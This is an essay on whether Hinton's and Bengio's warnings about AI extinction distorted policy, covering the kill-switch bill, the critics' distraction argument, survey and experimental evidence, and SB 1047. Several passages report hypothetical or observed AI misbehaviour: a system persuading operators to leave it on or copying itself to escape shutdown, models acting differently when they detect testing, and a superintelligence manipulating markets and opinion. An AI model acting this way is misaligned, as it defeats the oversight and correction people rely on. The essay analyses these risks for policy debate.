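By September 2026 Hinton was no longer the main source of alarm in Washington. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, had just left Anthropic because he thought neither company took the dangers seriously. A senior researcher still at Anthropic then put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" above 10 per cent (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*). OpenAI's AI agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had also been involved in a hacking incident. Reuters linked the growing calls for new rules to the two Anthropic researchers in *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (2026).

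Hinton had been giving much the same warning for more than three years, so his warning alone cannot explain why senators became alarmed that month. Sanders seems to have thought so too. When he invited colleagues to a private briefing on 16 September, he pointed them to Coxon's resignation post, according to Curi (2026) in *Scoop*. The three speakers were Hinton; Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute; and Ajeya Cotra, who had helped investigate the hacking incident. As Hinton left, he said that "perhaps a year" remained to set limits, Fourlis (2026) reported in Greek in *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*.

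That evening John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, tried to pass his AI Emergency Button Act, which would require every advanced model sold in the United States to have a "kill switch". He asked for unanimous consent, a shortcut that any single senator can block, and Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, objected. Anadolu Agency's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software for prescribing drugs. Paul proposed a committee to study superintelligence, but Kennedy refused because he thought it would cause more delay.

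Hinton told CNN the same week that a kill switch would not hold up in the long run. *Godfather of AI says kill switch won't save us from AI* (The News International, 2026) reported this and added that senators had heard his 10 to 20 per cent estimate on the Senate floor. Sanders had cited that figure six months earlier, in a speech about data centres, though a reader of the article could easily conclude that somebody had used it to promote a kill switch.

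The same article described Kennedy's bill as letting the government switch off a dangerous system, but Kennedy said that the companies would control the switch. The reporter may have confused his bill with a separate House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, which would give the government emergency power to order a shutdown, according to Rep. Lieu's office.

Hinton's point about intermediate goals suggests why he doubts the switch, since a system cannot achieve anything while it is off. One much more intelligent than its operators might persuade them to leave it on, or copy itself elsewhere before they switched it off. He therefore prefers a different approach, and in August he told an audience that researchers had to make AI systems "care about us more than they care about themselves", as CNN (2026) reported. Legislatures cannot simply order this, because nobody yet knows how to do it.

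Kennedy's bill could be worthwhile despite his doubt, because a kill switch could be useful even if it worked only on the models of the next few years. But his doubt does show that a probability of extinction is little help in judging a remedy. If the risk were 15 per cent, the middle of Hinton's range, a switch that prevented one catastrophe in ten would reduce it to 13.5 per cent, and one that prevented half would reduce it to 7.5 per cent. Senators needed to know which of these was closer to the truth and what the switch would cost, and they could not learn either from Hinton's estimate.

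Only one senator had to object to defeat Kennedy's bill, so the defeat is weak evidence of the bill's merits. But Kennedy also told Fox News, in *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026), that there was "no appetite in my caucus" to do anything. Sanders had a bill to ban superintelligence and Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, had a safety bill, but Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on any of the three. Senators were also negotiating a "duty of care" bill that was closer to SB 1047 than anything Sanders or Kennedy proposed. It would require developers to avoid catastrophic risks and let federal authorities seek court orders against dangerous models.

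## Did their stature distort policy priorities?

Some critics say that Hinton, Bengio and the people who echoed them pushed AI policy towards the wrong problems. The charge combines four claims:

1. Officials gave the warnings more weight than the arguments deserved, because of who made them.
2. This drew attention and effort away from present harms, such as discrimination, fraud and surveillance.
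3. Those harms should have come first.
4. The shift served AI companies.

The charge of distortion needs the first three. The claim about companies is separate, since a shift could benefit them without being a mistake.

Most critics object to talk of extinction in general and name neither man. On the day the extinction statement appeared, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) replied in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that other AI risks were more urgent and that industry leaders stood to gain from the alarm. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues argued in *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, an essay for the magazine Noema, that present harms deserved priority and might lose it. Three of the four work at Mila, the institute Bengio founded, and the fourth works at Google. AlgorithmWatch, a European group that studies automated decision-making, has published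 two similar critiques that also blame AI companies: *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, by Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), and *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, by Kayser-Bril (2026).

A few critics name Hinton or Bengio. Security researcher Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders list both men among the "doomsayers" in *AI Risks*, on Schneier on Security, and warn against letting such fears distract from more immediate concerns. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute said in 2024 that "Hinton and others" were making a speculative claim that took the focus off more important things. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) quotes her but mostly rejects the distraction argument. Even if extinction talk did crowd out other subjects, that would not show that the two men's fame was the reason.

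### Did officials defer too much?

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, a historical study that discusses Hinton, observe that policy leaders have often deferred to AI experts. Their main example is Guterres, who responded to the extinction statement by presenting it as the experts' shared view, although experts were deeply divided. A month earlier, Courthouse News had already reported, in *Scientists warn of AI dangers but don't agree on solutions*, that the pioneers raising the alarm did not necessarily agree on what the dangers were.

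Deferring to experts is often sensible. Fisher and Severini acknowledge that most people know little about how AI works and that governments need the cooperation of those who build it. But they object that a forecast of how AI will change society also rests on beliefs about history. Early in the twentieth century, the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal mining and predicted that technological progress would become almost infinitely fast by 2025. An expert on neural networks doesn't necessarily know more than Adams did about how long a trend will last. Hinton, who has called himself "mildly depressed", has attributed the difference between optimists and pessimists to temperament.

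Guterres therefore overstated the agreement among experts. But he named none of the signatories, and his overstatement doesn't show that he would have ignored the same statement from less famous people.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) doubts that the arguments behind Hinton's and Bengio's warnings deserved so much weight. He cites the warnings, the UK summit and SB 1047, and says that so much official concern needs a correspondingly strong argument. He questions the step that Hinton summarised by calling control a very good subgoal, and splits it into three claims, each stronger than the last: that power would help an AI system achieve most goals, that the system would therefore seek power, and that it would seek enough to disempower humanity for good. He points out that money would help him with many of his own goals, but he would not rob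 a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An AI system might have similar scruples.

Thorstad is right that the weakest claim does not establish the strongest, but his evidence that AI systems have scruples is less convincing. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether it would give everybody tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused on moral grounds. But a model can explain why something is wrong and still do it, and Bengio's 2026 report found that some models behave differently when they detect they are being tested. Thorstad's objection also does not rule out the other route to catastrophe, since a terrorist can misuse an AI system that does not seek power.

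A warning may also deserve attention before anyone has a complete argument for it. Price (2023), a Cambridge philosopher, argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the worse a failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Hospital emergency departments examine many people who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because sending home someone who is having one would be far worse. Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. Engineers warned that cold weather could make the seals in its booster rockets fail, managers overruled them, and all seven crew members died. NASA's managers had aimed for a risk of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put the real figure at about 1 in 100. For a technology that might kill everybody, Price suggests a crude upper limit on the risk, based on the airline safety level of about one serious accident in 10 million flights.

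Suppose a disaster has probability *p* and would cause a loss *L*, and a precaution costing *C* removes a fraction *r* of the risk. The precaution is worthwhile if *p* × *r* × *L* > *C*. When *L* is enormous, even a small *p* can be enough. But *r* matters just as much, and Price's principle gives no way to estimate it. The principle is therefore a good defence of Sunak's decision to commission a scientific report, which was cheap and could help governments estimate both *p* and *r*. It is a much weaker defence of Sanders's ban on data centres, which might have removed very little of the risk.

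Richards and colleagues object that such reasoning has no natural stopping point. If extinction counts as an infinite loss, any precaution with some chance of working passes the test, however small *p* is and however burdensome the precaution. They compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a small chance of eternal damnation outweighs everything else. Price anticipates a version of this objection and replies that it doesn't apply to AI, because experts' probability estimates are far from tiny. That is a reasonable answer, but it relies on those estimates, and the critics dispute how far to trust them.

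Survey results on catastrophic AI risk vary widely. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with training or experience in AI. Of these, 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43 per cent thought that people generally overstate them. At least a fifth must have held both views, which are compatible. Field also cites the much larger AI Impacts survey, in which roughly 40 per cent of respondents put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10 per cent.

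Field's sample is weak because only about 10 per cent of the 1,090 people contacted replied, and those with strong opinions may have been more likely to reply. The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety research. Perhaps they would worry more if they knew more, but people who find the danger silly may also choose not to read about it.

Even so, the surveys support politicians who said in 2023 that many AI researchers took the risk of catastrophe seriously, but not those who implied that experts agreed about it. Sunak, who told his audience that some experts thought extinction would never happen, described expert opinion more accurately than Guterres did.

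To test whether fame itself had any influence, a researcher would have to show officials the same warning under different names. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment with Hinton or Bengio. The nearest equivalent is a set of focus groups run by the consultancy Engagious (2026). Its researchers replaced a script's references to Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei with an account of the Hugging Face hacking incident, and found the new version considerably more persuasive. However, they changed the evidence as well as the names, and the public may trust technology executives less than scientists.

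Money and staff could also explain some of what critics attribute to the two scientists' fame. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that wealthy technology donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade, partly to urge elite institutions to take existential risk seriously. This created a supply of people for universities, think tanks and the federal government. For example, Loi and colleagues report that in 2022 a fellowship run by the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy placed a fellow with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later helped lead the Senate's work on AI. This was before either Hinton or Bengio began his public warnings.

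### Did present harms lose attention?

Richards and colleagues base the distraction argument on limited resources and attention: governments can pass only so many laws a year, funders have to choose what to support, and people take cues from one another about what to worry about. They also fear that rules written to prevent extinction would work badly for other problems. For instance, restricting the publication of AI models might help to prevent an uncontrollable system but make it harder to keep AI transparent or to prevent monopolies.

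The scarcity of attention does not by itself prove that warnings about extinction distorted policy priorities. Attention to extinction could displace attention to something unrelated to AI, or it could make people look harder at AI in general, as Swoboda and colleagues suggest. One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, so they are not neutral either.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) provides the most direct test. It reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly in the United States and some in Britain. Participants read five headlines with short introductions on either existential risk, immediate harms or AI's benefits, while a control group read none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within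 ten years, or how much they would matter.

The existential headlines did have an effect. They raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If they had also distracted people, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen. This is what happened to them:

| Rating of immediate harms | Scale | Study 1 (3,000 people) | Study 2 (3,000 people) | Study 3 (4,800 people) |
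|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1–5 | +0.18 | not reported | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 1–10 | not reported | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they occurred | 1–10 | not reported | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the rise of 0.18 remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses. The fall of 0.42, the only result that favours the distraction argument, narrowly missed significance (adjusted *p* = 0.051) and did not recur in the larger third study.

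The paper's title is a little stronger than this evidence supports. Reading five headlines once may do less than years of news coverage, and Hoes and Gilardi varied the content of the warning without testing who gave it. Using opinion data to study policy also has a deeper problem, because a survey respondent can rate two dangers nine out of ten, while a committee chair with time for one more hearing has to choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, likewise treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals and leaves open what happens to funding and regulatory attention.

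Surveys of legislators would help, but few exist. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) mentions only one earlier study of American policymakers' opinions on AI, which covered 690 local officials' views on uses such as driverless cars and automated surgery.

Legislators' actions are better evidence of their priorities. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which addressed catastrophic risks, as well as bills on specific harms. According to KQED's *California Blinks*, Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 but signed 17 bills on specific problems with generative AI that year. Swoboda and colleagues cite his deepfake laws as a sign that politicians can deal with present harms while scrutinising proposals about future ones. They also cite President Biden's executive order on AI, which covered bias, disinformation, fraud and lost jobs.

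Hinton's and Bengio's support for SB 1047 did not crowd out everything else, since California still enacted 17 narrow AI laws, but it may have had a smaller effect. Nobody knows what else legislators would have passed without SB 1047, and the 17 laws may achieve less than one broad one. KQED contrasts California's piecemeal approach with the comprehensive laws in Colorado and the European Union. A critic could suspect that SB 1047 used up the effort that a comprehensive law needed, but would have to find a bill that stalled because its sponsors or staff were busy with SB 1047. Loi and colleagues, writing a year later, do not name one.

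Europe is a better example for the critics. Kayser-Bril points out that in September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction statement and, seconds later, praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States. A few months later, he writes, she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act. She does seem to have talked about extinction while weakening protection against present harms. But Kayser-Bril offers no evidence that the warning caused her push to weaken the Act, and ordinary company lobbying could explain it just as well.

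Funding is harder to judge. Loi and colleagues note that Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) reports that researchers who study present harms see an imbalance in resources, which people on the other side dispute. The $336 million came at the expense of research on present harms only if the donors would otherwise have funded that research. Donors who care mainly about human extinction might have spent the money on preventing pandemics instead.

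### Should present harms have come first?

Lazar and colleagues argued that a global priority should be urgent as well as important. They wrote that existing AI systems were already hurting people in 2023, whereas runaway AI probably depended on a scientific advance that nobody could predict. They also asked why anyone should trust governments to handle future risks if those governments would not do the hard work of addressing present ones.

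Richards and colleagues thought there would be time to react, because an AI system would need fully automated mines, power stations and chip factories before it could do without people, and people could intervene at each step. Swoboda and colleagues reply that a system much more intelligent than people could manipulate markets and public opinion to get what it needed. If they are right, people would have to intervene before such a system exists, when the danger is easiest to dismiss.

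The argument from urgency has weakened since 2023. By September 2026, OpenAI's agents had been involved in the Hugging Face incident, which made controlling AI systems a present problem as well as a future one, though it came nowhere near causing extinction. Engagious found that its focus groups stopped considering such problems implausible once they heard about the incident.

Hinton and Bengio have also asked governments to act on present harms. Hinton's banquet speech asked them to deal with several urgently, and Bengio has called for immediate rules against bots that pass as people. Richards and colleagues accept that people who want to prioritize extinction risk usually want to prioritize present harms too, but answer that nobody can prioritize everything. They have a point, because the extinction statement did not mention discrimination or fraud, and an official who read only that statement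 would not learn that its first two signatories also worried about them.

Loi and colleagues object to the arithmetic behind such rankings. They argue that when even a 1 per cent chance of extinction is multiplied by all the people who might ever live, the result outweighs any present injustice. The comparison is still difficult if future generations are left out. A safety law that cut the chance of a disaster killing a million people from 1 per cent to 0.9 per cent would save 1,000 lives on average. If it cut the chance only to 0.99 per cent, it would save 100. Nobody can yet measure such risks finely enough to tell these cases apart, so a legislator could not say whether the law was better or worse than one on faulty medical software that would reliably save 500.

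The disagreement is partly about values, so better numbers would not end it. Bristow and colleagues associate concern about extinction with protecting the greatest number of people, including those not yet born, and concern about present harms with helping those who already bear the heaviest burdens. Legislators don't always have to choose between these aims. Bristow and colleagues find that people focused on extinction and people focused on present harms support many of the same policies, and both groups want developers to assess the impact of their systems.

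### Did the AI companies benefit?

Lazar and colleagues thought the executives who signed the extinction statement were proposing rules that would strengthen their own position. Loi and colleagues add that companies are comfortable discussing extinction because it threatens no current product. In their view, profits are safe as long as AI remains controllable and no longer matter if it doesn't. Kayser-Bril compares AI companies to tobacco companies, which answered evidence of harm by asking for more research. He argues that AI companies draw attention to enormous future harms to make present ones look small.

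Kayser-Bril attributes the extinction statement to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic and leaves out the scientists, although Hinton and Bengio signed it first. Hinton had just left Google and Bengio was a university professor, so it is unlikely that either wanted to protect company profits. Richards and colleagues think most of the researchers raising the alarm are sincere, but executives could still have exploited it.

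The dispute over SB 1047 counts against the idea that the warnings simply served the industry. OpenAI and other large technology companies opposed the bill, which would have turned the warnings into legal duties. This evidence is limited, because a company can welcome talk of catastrophe that leads to voluntary promises and still fight any law it would have to obey. But the bill would also have done little to shut out small competitors, since it exempted cheaper models. The companies were also divided over it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said after the veto that the final version had been "a promising first step", according to KQED.

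Companies have used the distraction argument too. Swoboda and colleagues cite Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, who said current problems deserved full attention and was sceptical of futuristic predictions. Companies can use either concern to oppose regulation, citing present harms against a bill on catastrophic risk or extinction against a bill on discrimination.
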